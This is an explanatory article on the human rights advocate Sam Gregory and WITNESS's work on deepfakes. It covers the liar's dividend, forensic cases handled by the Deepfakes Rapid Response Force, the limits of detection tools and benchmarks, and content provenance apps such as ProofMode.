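# Sam Gregory on Deepfakes, Detection and Content Provenance

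## Who is Sam Gregory, and what does "Prepare, Don't Panic" mean?

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate who works on how deepfakes affect people's trust in video and what companies and governments should do about them. He spent 25 years at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to expose human rights abuses. In 2018 he started its work on AI-made media under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". He became executive director in early 2023 and, as WITNESS announced, stepped down on 28 August 2026. He is now a visiting scholar at American University, and his Tech Policy Press contributor page also lists him as a board member of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian.

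### WITNESS before deepfakes

WITNESS grew out of George Holliday's home video of Los Angeles police officers striking Rodney King, a Black motorist, more than fifty times after a traffic stop in March 1991. The musician Peter Gabriel, who had carried a camcorder on Amnesty's concert tours, saw the tape as proof of what handheld video could do and became the main founder of WITNESS. At the state trial, however, defence lawyers challenged the tape shot by shot, and the jury convicted none of the four officers. In Computer Says Maybe's *Straight to Video*, a podcast episode from late 2025, Gregory recalled that WITNESS once used the slogan "seeing is believing" and that he used to object that this was not always true. He thinks a video leads to accountability only when it reaches an audience ready to see it and an institution able to act on it.

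He joined WITNESS in 2000, before online video. In the late 2000s WITNESS ran a video-sharing site, the Hub, with rules on consent and context that the commercial sites lacked, but closed it because the audience was on YouTube. After that, WITNESS tended to build small tools and use them to persuade large companies. ObscuraCam, a phone app it developed with the Guardian Project around 2010, let people blur faces before police at a checkpoint could seize the phone. Another tool, ProofMode, attached data that helps show a recording is genuine. WITNESS's *Sam Gregory, Executive Director* credits this work with prompting YouTube's face-blurring feature and influencing C2PA, the technical standard for recording where media came from.

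The policy side of the same thinking appeared in "Cameras Everywhere", a report that Gregory (2011), in *Cameras Everywhere*, introduced to readers of Global Voices. Its lead author was Sameer Padania, who drew on talks with more than 40 specialists. WITNESS's *Cameras Everywhere* recommended that technology companies:

- permit, or at least tolerate, anonymous and pseudonymous accounts;
- let users blur faces and disguise voices at the moment of upload;
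- check what hidden data, such as location and time, a file gives away;
- assess the effect of their policies on human rights, publish the findings, and explain takedowns in public.

It also urged European lawmakers to review data protection law for "visual privacy", and governments to tighten export controls on technology that repressive states use against their citizens. None of this concerned AI fakery, but Gregory's later demands start from the same two premises, that a witness's safety depends on design choices at a few companies and that the person filming may have good reason to stay anonymous.

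### Synthetic media, deepfakes and shallowfakes

"Synthetic media" is a neutral term for images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, wholly or in part. For example, the footballer David Beckham appears to speak about malaria in several languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, in a campaign film that used software to match his lips to other people's voices.

A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they didn't, or an event that never happened. In a well-known 2018 video, the actor and director Jordan Peele made a realistic Barack Obama appear to speak Peele's words. The word first meant a face swap, and early versions relied on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates fake faces, a second classifies faces as real or fake, and the first improves when its fakes are detected. People now use other techniques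 as well. Gregory told Carnegie Council in January 2024 that he still uses "deepfake" for the whole range because that is the word people use.

A shallowfake is made without AI, by giving a real recording a false caption, cutting it or changing its speed. In 2019, a slowed-down video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (Johnson, 2020) describes a worse case from India. Someone cut the educational message from the end of a staged film about child abduction, the rest circulated as if it were real, and mobs lynched innocent people.

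### What the slogan opposed

When deepfakes appeared in late 2017, commentators began to write about an "infocalypse" and the end of truth. WITNESS responded by holding a meeting on 11 June 2018 with First Draft, a project on misinformation then at Harvard. Thirty technologists, machine-learning researchers, journalists and human rights investigators attended. According to WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), the organisers wanted to prepare before a crisis arrived and to challenge "technopocalyptic" narratives, which they argued themselves damage public trust in video.

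They did not think the danger imaginary. A month later WITNESS (2018) listed five kinds of harm:

- edits that add or remove things in a recording and so spoil it as evidence;
- convincing doubles of real people who incite violence;
- fakes that borrow the look of a news outlet;
- floods of falsehood that overwhelm fact-checkers;
- the excuse, for anyone caught on camera, that the footage is a deepfake.

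Researchers now call that last one the liar's dividend.

Gregory had two reasons for asking people not to panic. The first was that there was still time to act. In 2019 he told an audience at an MIT Technology Review event that this was "the calm before the storm", since malicious use was still rare and the tools had not reached phones. The second was that if people hear often enough that any video may be fake, those with something to hide can dismiss real ones. In *Preparing for deepfakes against journalism* (2019), a case study in News Report 2019 for the European Broadcasting Union, he warned journalists not to adopt a "you-can't-believe-anything" approach too quickly, because the facts did not yet justify it.

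He and WITNESS proposed fairly unglamorous measures instead. The 2018 meeting recommended research into tracking a file from capture to sharing without exposing the person who filmed it, playbooks for newsrooms, joint training for forensic scientists and human rights investigators, and a reverse video search. Investigators could already debunk a recycled photograph in about thirty seconds by searching for earlier copies, but for video they had to search with single still frames. WITNESS's project page, *Prepare, Don't Panic*, later set out twelve steps. The first is to tone down the rhetoric and treat deepfakes as "an evolution, not a rupture" of existing problems. The second is to deal with the harm already being done by gender-based violence and cyberbullying.

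Gregory accepts that his argument about timing no longer holds. He told Carnegie Council that through 2022 he kept saying he was not worried about elections, but that by 2024 he was, mainly because of cloned voices. In the same interview, he thought the tools still could not turn a typed sentence into a realistic video. A month later, OpenAI showed Sora, which did roughly that. His argument about panic has held up better. Journalists send suspicious recordings to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS service that has forensic experts examine them. Gregory said that perhaps most of those cases involved real footage that someone was calling fake.

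### The meetings in Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia

The organisers of the 2018 meeting noted that their guest list included too few people from the Global South. WITNESS spent the next two years trying to fill this gap. It began in Rio de Janeiro in 2019 with community activists, then held three larger workshops, whose results appear in WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019), Johnson's report, and WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020). At each workshop, participants heard briefings on the technology, then put coloured stickers on a wall of possible threats.

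| Workshop | Who took part | Threats they put first | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, 25 July 2019 | More than 25 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists | Attacks on the credibility of journalists and activists; sexual fakes; attacks on social movements; loss of video's value as evidence | Cheap detection tools that explain their results; a way to trace old videos shared on WhatsApp; media literacy for grassroots communities |
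| Pretoria, 26 November 2019 | 30 people, from six African countries, the UK and Italy | Attacks on the credibility of public figures, rights defenders and journalists; a few good fakes planted in a genuine leak; gender-based attacks | Clear guides to detection methods and their limits; image search inside WhatsApp; shared forensic facilities; training in local languages |
| Petaling Jaya, Malaysia, 3 March 2020 | 35 people from Southeast Asia, India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan | A "zero trust" society; election misinformation; attacks on news; among specific threats, gender-based attacks on activists and journalists | Access to detection; a database of experts; shared forensic capacity; short videos in several languages |

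The concerns differed most from the debate in Washington over who would make the fakes. Americans tended to picture a foreign power forging a statement by a senior official. In Pretoria, Johnson reports, grassroots groups feared that their own governments would doctor video to justify a police operation, or to falsely blame an activist for something so that opponents would attack him. In Malaysia, participants named Myanmar, West Papua, Sri Lanka and southern Thailand as places where the state might use fakes to spark mob violence or cover up its own violence. They also distrusted the proposed solutions, because governments in the region were already using laws against "hoaxes" to silence critics. WITNESS (2019) concluded that fear of deepfakes varies with how much people trust their government and how much dissent it tolerates.

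Lana Souza, a journalist from the Complexo do Alemão, a group of favelas in Rio, said in São Paulo that people in her community care more about their reputation and getting home alive than about how a deepfake works. A faked video could set drug dealers or the police against them.

These votes are limited evidence. Fewer than a hundred people took part in the three workshops, WITNESS chose whom to invite, and most of the threats they voted on came from its earlier meetings. The briefings probably influenced the results too. In Malaysia, a WITNESS talk on gender-based violence came just before the vote, and Gregory had argued that morning that there was cause for serious concern. The rankings are better read as the judgement of people who verify video or run campaigns for a living, and cannot represent public opinion in Brazil or Southeast Asia. The briefings had little influence on the demand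 for usable tools, which came up at all three workshops.

WITNESS held another two-day workshop in São Paulo in May 2024. WITNESS's *Fortifying the truth in the age of synthetic media* (2024) describes how the subject had by then widened to generative AI, including its opportunities as well as its threats.

### Shallowfakes first

Journalists in São Paulo said that they spent their days dealing with old videos that had been given new captions, and that YouTube and WhatsApp still gave them no easy way to check one. The workshop report concluded that deepfake detection was "a luxury" until they had that. The Pretoria group asked WITNESS to keep working on shallowfakes. Some participants in Malaysia doubted that the public needed to learn the difference between shallowfakes and deepfakes, since how a video was made to mislead hardly matters to someone deciding whether to forward it.

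Gregory was already inclined this way; the request for reverse video search dates from 2018. The meetings gave him a reason that technical experts in the United States were less likely to see. A newsroom with few staff and several working languages gets little from a laboratory tool that detects AI-made faces if its staff can't trace a recycled clip. But his emphasis on recycled footage helps less when the footage is new and synthetic, because a search for an earlier copy finds nothing.

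### Sexual deepfakes

WITNESS repeatedly said that deepfakes were already causing sexual harm and that political harm was a matter of time. Deepfakes began with people putting actresses' faces into pornography. In India, someone made a pornographic deepfake of the journalist Rana Ayyub, who had spoken out about a gang rape, and the video spread on WhatsApp with her phone number. At the São Paulo workshop, Joana Varon, director of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights, described an app that undressed people in photographs but worked only on women.

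All three workshops discussed the subject at length, and at two of them WITNESS cited a 2019 estimate by Deeptrace, a Dutch detection company, that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornography that targeted women. That percentage covers only the videos Deeptrace could find. It excludes videos people shared privately and doesn't measure how many women were affected.

By November 2023 the volume of sexual deepfakes had grown a great deal. Gregory (2023), in *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cited an analysis projecting that more sexual deepfake videos would be produced that year than in all earlier years combined. The analysis covered only public sites that host such videos and excluded still images. He also pointed to cases in schools in the United States, Spain and Brazil, where the targets were girls. Such fakes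 need not be good to do damage, he told the committee, so the damage never depended mainly on better technology. He concluded from the consultations that deepfakes do the most harm to people already at risk because of their sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or profession.

Later events support his view. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had it digitally undress women and girls in photographs, in public replies on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That category is broader than nude fakes of real women, so the number can't be compared directly with the older counts of videos. But a mainstream product would now make such pictures on request, whereas in 2019 people had to find a specialised app or forum.

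### Why he does not oppose the technology

Gregory does not want the tools banned. Two artists who used them spoke at the São Paulo workshop. Bruno Sartori makes comic deepfakes of Brazilian politicians, and Marlus Araújo had built a museum installation that let visitors move President Jair Bolsonaro's face. Their work showed audiences what the technology could do, and did so faster than a lecture would. Participants suggested enlisting satirists to teach the public about fakes.

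From August to October 2020, WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio at MIT took up the question in a web series, "Deepfakery". It had six episodes and 20 panellists, from activists and archivists to engineers, according to Immerse's *A summary of key insights from Deepfakery*. Gregory hosted the episode on satire and faking the powerful, and his colleague Corin Faife led the next, on when parody becomes disinformation. Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick then examined that problem in *Just Joking!*, a report for WITNESS and MIT named after the excuse people give when someone objects to a cruel or deceptive fake. Governments that dislike mockery would welcome a rule strict enough to remove every deceptive video, because it would also remove a lot of satire. But a blanket exemption for jokes would protect people who harass women and call it humour.

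Synthetic faces can also protect people. WITNESS devoted an episode to *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary about gay and lesbian Chechens fleeing persecution. The film-makers used AI to cover their subjects' faces with other people's, so that viewers could still see expressions a blur would have hidden. This is arguably a better way to protect identities than ObscuraCam, which addressed the same problem in 2010. The people on screen agree to the disguise and the audience knows about it, the reverse of what happened to Ayyub.

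Gregory took the same position on the podcast in 2025, after OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own phone app. He said he was not against AI video as such, and that his colleagues were considering using it to show abuse that no camera could reach. He objected to the choices behind the app. He said it treated using a person's likeness as fine until that person complained, and made faking events an everyday joke.

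### The TED talk

In 2023 Gregory combined his remedies into three steps in a TED talk, "When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?" He told Carnegie Council that the title refers to the journalists and human rights defenders who gather information firsthand and whose accounts people are quickest to doubt.

The first is to get detection tools, and the skill to use them, to the journalists, rights defenders and election officials who need them most. He does not want everyone to have a detector, because people quickly learn to defeat tools that are open to all. He considers reaching these groups one of the easier problems, since much of what is missing is money.

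The second is provenance, a record that travels with a piece of media and shows how people and software made it. Gregory compares it to a recipe. He resists the simpler label "made with AI" because so much ordinary content now has some AI in it that viewers would learn little from a yes-or-no label.

His third step is a "pipeline of responsibility", in which everyone from the developers of AI models to the platforms that carry the results has duties, and the viewer is not the main line of defence. A story from 2018 that he often tells, and that opens his *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*, suggests why. Siwei Lyu, a researcher at the University at Albany, published a paper showing that people in deepfake videos did not blink at a normal rate, and the press turned this into advice for spotting deepfakes. About two weeks later somebody sent Lyu a deepfake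 that blinked, but people went on repeating the advice.

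## Can detection tools settle what is real?

Detection is the analysis of a finished file for signs that AI made or changed it. Analysts need it both to expose fakes and to defend real recordings that powerful people have called fake. Defending a real recording is usually harder, because finding no trace of AI does not prove that AI wasn't used.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by calling a real recording fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a politician could benefit. He can make people who would have believed the story unsure of it, or he can blame his opponents for the supposed fake, which gives his supporters a reason to stand by him.

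In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos". That year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, blamed his opponents for "phony" tapes in which he insulted women and Black people, although experts had authenticated them. Neither man needed AI to make the excuse, but deepfakes make it easier to believe. Such doubt can also spread without a guilty person starting it. In Gabon, a rumour that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

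### How the Rapid Response Force works

WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 for people who have a disputed file and no forensic laboratory. Its work, as anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, a WITNESS report on detection tools, describe it, runs roughly like this:

1. A journalist, fact-checker or human rights group sends in a suspicious file, or a recording that somebody has called fake.
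2. WITNESS passes it to forensic teams at universities and detection companies. A team may decline if the quality is too poor.
3. The teams run their own tools. Where enough genuine material of the speaker exists, they can compare the disputed voice or face with it.
4. WITNESS puts the findings into plain language, and explains what made them uncertain and why teams disagreed.
5. The journalist weighs the result against other evidence and decides what to publish.

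### The Tamil Nadu recordings

An early case arose in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the state leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, released a noisy 26-second recording. A voice like that of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "machine-generated". Annamalai then released a clearer, 56-second clip in which the voice criticised the minister's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang".

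The technology news site Rest of World sent both clips to the Force, and three teams tested them. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports their findings.

| Team | 26-second clip | 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Too noisy to judge | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its software |
| University of Naples Federico II | Opening matched his voice; the rest matched less well, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
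| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake", partly because words dropped out | Likely authentic |

The Naples team collected 50 minutes of clean speech by Thiagarajan from YouTube and measured how far each clip departed from it. The three teams used different methods, so their agreement on the longer clip is good evidence, and his denial of that clip was probably false. But the tests did not rule out the possibility that Annamalai had released one real recording and one fake. One of DeepMedia's reasons is also less convincing now. Its chief executive said it would be extremely difficult for any current text-to-speech system to produce that southern Indian accent so well, but a better system could remove that difficulty.

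The case shows why Gregory treats audio as the hardest format. In his 2023 testimony to Congress, he said that software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, at a time when most people could not make a convincing video of a complex scene. A politician could therefore plausibly blame AI for a leaked recording. Gregory also cited a study in which people recognised fake speech only 73 per cent of the time. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*, Gregory (2024) pointed out that there is no reverse search for audio.

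### Cases from elections and wars

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts judged it authentic. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) gives mostly evidence that any careful viewer could check: several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. anlen considered such a scene almost impossible to fake with the AI of the time. Like DeepMedia's point about accents, this argument weakens as generators improve. Separate recordings from other people in the crowd would hold up better.

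A supposedly leaked phone call between the Indian politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee spread just before Delhi voted in May 2024. Rebelo (2024), in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*, reported that it was fake. The Force handled what appears to be the same call, which anlen and Wojciak say was difficult to analyze because the voices overlapped.

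Files from the wars in Ukraine and Sudan were harder to assess. Pro-Russian accounts circulated an image of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, and used it to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. Detection tools gave conflicting answers about whether AI had altered the image, so, according to anlen, analysts had to trace related accounts and look for other images in the same style. In Sudan, a walkie-talkie recording seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors' training data contained no radio speech, so the experts had little confidence in any answer, and the case stayed open. An inconclusive result is better than a wrong one, but it still allows a commander to deny giving the order.

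### How common are false claims of fakery?

Gregory told Congress in November 2023 that cases of the liar's dividend were "the most prevalent" among the deepfake claims WITNESS analysed. In *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* (2025), he put the share at one third of recent cases. Both statements can be true, since a third may still be the largest group. If the share did fall, the most likely reason is that people sent in more fakes as the generators improved, which would not mean that fewer people were falsely calling real content fake.

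Both figures describe the Force's workload, not how common the problem is in the world. People send the Force a file only if they know WITNESS exists, can't settle the question themselves, and think it matters enough. The Force therefore never receives obvious fakes or real videos that nobody disputes. Gregory gave no number of cases with either figure.

Outside counts of deceptive AI in the 2024 elections are patchy. Rebelo found at least three voice clones in the days before Delhi voted, including two that imitated Hindi news anchors to show a candidate ahead in the polls. There may have been more, because fact-checkers can count only what they come across. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* reports that Indian parties spent an estimated $50 million on AI content they had authorised. Nilesh Christopher, the journalist who reported the Tamil Nadu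 case, told the magazine that it was "the year of AI experiments" and not yet an AI election.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) similarly reports that most deepfakes came from obscure accounts and reached few people, although the rare realistic ones drew more engagement than most political categories. Gregory broadly agrees. In a July 2025 talk in Geneva, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he said that deepfakes were not destabilising elections but that their use was rising steadily.

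### Does crying "fake" work?

Schiff and colleagues tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal involving one of four politicians no longer in office, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. Some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. All participants said how much they would support him.

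When a politician claimed that a written report was fake, his support rose by 0.17 standard deviations if he spread uncertainty and by 0.21 if he blamed his opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support him fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people from the other party became less opposed to him. Calling the report fake also gained him more support than apologising did.

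The tactic mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed an effect. In that test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people had by then heard more about deepfakes, or that the recent midterm elections had made them more partisan. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check can wipe out the politician's gain, which is encouraging for the Force's work if its verdicts are clear and arrive in time.

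These results should reassure anyone who has video, but they are weak evidence about Gregory's hardest cases. The experiments did not test audio-only scandals, and they ended before cloned voices and generated video became common. Survey responses to an embarrassing remark also may not show how people would respond to evidence of a war crime.

Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied comments on X about an authentic leaked recording that the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol had called AI-made in July 2023. Of 105 comments, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of his claim and only 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many commenters thought the inside jokes and local slang were too good for a machine to have produced.

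Mohamed also examined the reaction to an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust, but this often had little to do with the sound. Distrust of the person who posted it made up 37 per cent of the reasons she recorded, and suspicion of AI only 10.3 per cent. Some commenters believed the voice was real and defended what it said. She chose the most-liked comments, which may not represent Sudanese opinion or even the other comments. Still, her results suggest that many people decide what to believe based on whom they trust, and that a forensic report may not change their minds.

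### Detection equity

The first step Gregory proposes in his TED talk is "detection equity", which means getting detection tools and skills to the people who need them most. The videos they receive may have lost the traces a detector looks for, because phones and messaging apps compress a video each time somebody forwards it. A purported video of the Philippine president taking cocaine was too low in quality for the tools to analyse. By contrast, anlen and Wojciak describe a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president as close to ideal for detection, because the adviser faced the camera and spoke with no background noise.

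Detection also depends on the speaker's language and appearance, and on how many recordings of their voice exist. Some tools could not process Khmer when a leaked recording seemed to capture a former Cambodian prime minister ordering an assassination. In a video of a Ghanaian politician, heavy compression and his darker skin made the results uncertain, and researchers have found that popular training sets consist largely of white faces. Comparing a recording with genuine samples of the speaker's voice helps when the speaker is a finance minister with speeches on YouTube, but it could not help a local journalist in Venezuela who had few recordings.

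People also have to interpret a detector's results, and fact-checkers told WITNESS that they found confidence scores hard to understand. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a picture of President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo through public detectors, and one tool flagged the original photograph as manipulated. Experts from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, who had better tools, identified the altered version. Gregory told Congress that public use of online detectors had increased doubt about real footage.

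A detector that works equally well on every face and accent needs pictures and voice recordings from many more communities, and anlen and Wojciak warn that police could use such collections for surveillance.

### What 90 per cent accuracy means

In the same testimony, Gregory estimated that detection at scale was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90 per cent accuracy, even in the best case and with several techniques combined. How useful that accuracy is depends on how many of the files being checked are fake.

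This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 clips, 100 are synthetic and 900 are real, and a detection tool is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds. It correctly flags 90 of the synthetic clips but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 real ones, so half of its 180 flags are false. The table shows the results when the assumptions are changed one at a time.

| Synthetic clips in 1,000 | Accuracy on both kinds | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
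|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 85% | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

A platform that scanned every upload for a rare kind of fake would be near the top of the table. The Force is probably nearer the bottom, because somebody already has a reason to doubt each file it receives, so a result from the same tool is more useful to its experts. But many of its files are real recordings that a powerful person has called fake, and that person could cite a false alarm as evidence. Asking three teams instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes, and a noisy file can mislead all three at once.

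### What detectors achieve in 2026

Detectors still score better in laboratory tests than on fakes in circulation. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated in 2024 and found that the older academic test sets no longer represented them. Both open-source and commercial detectors did poorly on the new collection, though the open-source ones improved a good deal after further training on similar material.

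In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) tested leading detectors on deepfakes from recent tools and found that they still failed to generalise to them without retraining. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a trial of 19 face-swap detectors on 1,000 videos, half real and half fake, from ten collections. One detector had an AUC of 0.845, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. All 19 detectors also depended on other software to find and follow the face, and did much worse when that software failed.

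Gregory's estimate of 85 to 90 per cent refers to accuracy, so the AUC of 0.845 can't be used to confirm or refute it. The failures on unfamiliar fakes suggest that his estimate was, if anything, too high for conditions outside the laboratory. Retraining restores a detector's performance only until the next generator appears.

### TRIED and the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS benchmark

WITNESS has responded by trying to change how people judge detectors. TRIED, which stands for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection, is a checklist with six criteria. anlen and Wojciak ask whether a tool:

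- works on real-world files, including compressed video and noisy audio;
- explains its results and admits what it can't analyse;
- is affordable and usable by people without programming skills or a steady internet connection;
- performs fairly across languages, skin tones and regions;
- receives regular updates, and has a plan for its withdrawal when they stop;
- fits into a wider investigation and does not claim to settle the matter alone.

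The criteria can conflict. A developer who explains exactly how a detector works also helps people evade it, so anlen and Wojciak recommend disclosing the general kind of training data but not the details. TRIED also produces no score. A newsroom can use it to question a supplier, but two newsrooms could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

The other project supplies files for testing detection tools. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025), which Gregory co-authored, describes a collection that Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS produced together. The first version held more than 50,000 items. The team made 10,000 audio clips with 40 voice generators, then added three altered copies of each, with random noise, background sounds or a change of speed. The collection also included 10,750 images and 270 videos from dozens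 of generators. The team took only a few samples from each generator because it considers variety more useful than volume and did not want developers to train on them.

WITNESS added real cases from the Force, each with one of three labels. Experts labelled a file "likely-manipulated" if they found evidence of AI manipulation, "likely-authentic" if they found none, and "inconsistent" if poor quality, compression or a gap in language or context prevented a conclusion. These judgements could be wrong, but the "inconsistent" label lets a tester see whether a detector gives a confident answer where the experts did not.

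The collection has two weaknesses that bear on Gregory's concerns. The 50,000 generated items are all fakes, so testers can use them to measure how many fakes a detector misses but not how often it labels a real recording as fake. Testers need the Force's authentic cases or files from elsewhere to measure that. The generated speech also uses transcripts from VCTK, an English-language collection, so it is of little help to a reporter with a recording in Khmer.

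The 2025 paper's main text explains how to test detectors but gives no scores for any of them. A journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, followed in March 2026, and Microsoft lists an update to the files that spring.

### From Sora to Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora to paying users in December 2024. Gregory responded with an essay that had the phrase "still time to prepare" in its full title. He thought Sora handled human movement too badly to produce believable protest footage. He worried more about subtler uses, such as extending a real picture forward in time to falsely show what happened next, or copying the shaky handheld look that makes people trust an eyewitness video. He gave OpenAI some credit for attaching C2PA data and building an internal search engine for videos made with Sora.

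Gregory's 2025 essay, written after Sora 2, has a different tone and different cases. He warned of "a fog of doubt" and ended with "The clock on visual truth is ticking." In one case, a video showed an invented protester confessing to violence, and people who shared it believed it despite its AI labels. In another, somebody turned a still photograph into a fake video of a prison bombing, which a foreign influence campaign then spread. Human rights groups had begun asking WITNESS to confirm evidence of atrocities that nobody had yet challenged.

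The change is reasonable given how quickly the tools improved, but it runs the risk Gregory warned journalists about in 2019, because a guilty official can now quote him. Gregory did write that society was not yet at the cliff edge, but readers can miss that qualification more easily than the title.

In the same essay he called detection "essential but insufficient". It is needed because people who want to deceive will avoid or remove any label, but experts can examine only selected, high-profile files. Their work takes too much labour to cover the internet, and the results need explaining to a public that may not want to believe them.

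Even a genuine file does not always contain the answer people are looking for. When an explosion hit the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, bystanders filmed the flames, and several newsrooms analysed the footage to find out who was responsible. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* (2026) reports that some of their investigations contradicted one another and that corrections followed. A perfect deepfake detector would not have resolved that disagreement.

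## How should media show how it was made?

Experts who examine a finished file often can't establish whether it is real. Gregory therefore also wants media to carry provenance, a record of how it was made, which he called the "recipe" in his TED talk. But the details that make a recording believable, such as where and when a phone captured it, can also lead the police to the person who filmed it.

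### ProofMode and other capture apps

WITNESS was working on this four years before deepfakes appeared. In late 2013 it and the Guardian Project, an activist software collective, released InformaCam, an app that later became ProofMode. ProofMode runs in the background on a phone. When the owner takes a photo or video, the app saves extra data about the circumstances, then hashes and signs the file.

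A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so an investigator who has the original hash can tell whether a copy is identical. The app signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key.

In WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), Gabriela Ivens and Gregory compared seven apps of this kind. All seven recorded GPS location and network signals such as Wi-Fi. Most also recorded altitude, language settings, and the phone's make, model and unique ID. Software can check whether these details are consistent, which makes it harder to fake a time or place. But somebody can still photograph a fake picture on a screen, or insert a fake as the image passes from the camera to the app.

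Gregory explained why activists want such tools in a talk at the 2020 launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a project of Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter. In the version WITNESS published as *Authenticity infrastructure* (2020), he said that people who take risks to film abuse fear that no one is watching or listening. Many want a way to show that their footage is genuine, provided they control when, where and how they use it.

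### Who is disbelieved when proof becomes normal?

Ivens and Gregory interviewed 21 developers, academics and other specialists, and set out 14 dilemmas. The "ticks" in their title are the check marks a platform might put on verified media. Their main concern was a "ratchet effect", in which people start to expect proof from all recordings once some come with it, and a witness who can't provide it loses credibility.

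Many witnesses can't use verification apps. Their phones may be old or have no reliable GPS signal. Some use "rooted" phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, and several apps won't verify pictures from those phones. Gregory compared this to Pokémon Go, a game that stopped working for millions of people in the Global South when its makers blocked rooted phones. Other witnesses have good reasons not to use the apps. In Rio de Janeiro, people who filmed police violence have had to leave their homes after someone identified them, and in some places being caught with a verification app is dangerous.

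Access to authentication technology also depends on who has power. Ivens and Gregory pointed out that one company, Amber, was mainly putting its technology into the body cameras of American police. An officer would then have authenticated footage of a confrontation, while the protester would have an ordinary phone video.

Three of the other dilemmas have become more important since 2019:

- **Surveillance.** Colour printers add tiny yellow dots that identify the machine, and these helped investigators find Reality Winner, who leaked a US intelligence document in 2017. A signature on a video could identify a source in the same way.
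- **Ticks that work too well.** Viewers may treat a tick as an endorsement, and become suspicious of everything without one.
- **Courts.** Judges and juries may come to expect technical proof that poorer defendants and victims can't afford.

A tick also does little about shallowfakes. Gregory had seen one real video of a person being burned alive recirculated with false claims that it came from Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma, inciting violence each time. The footage was authentic, so a simple tick would have made the false claims more convincing. A record of the original date and place could have exposed them, but only if the record survived each upload and people looked at it.

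Ivens and Gregory had no measurements of the ratchet effect because few people used the apps yet. They deliberately raised the problem early, citing the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do and hard to change once everybody depends on it. They also extended the WITNESS slogan to "Prepare, don't panic, but don't over prepare, either."

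### Frontline and distant witnesses

Gregory developed the argument in a December 2021 article in *Journalism*. The article drew on WITNESS's consultations about deepfakes and covered both "frontline" witnesses, who film events, and "distant" ones, who follow a livestream, re-edit footage or analyse it from elsewhere. Gregory (2024) summarises the reasoning in his doctoral thesis, *From Social Media to Deepfakes*. Human rights defenders and local journalists already face what he calls radical doubt. Deepfakes add to that doubt, and the proposed remedies could increase it further if these people have no access to detection and no say in how companies design provenance tools.

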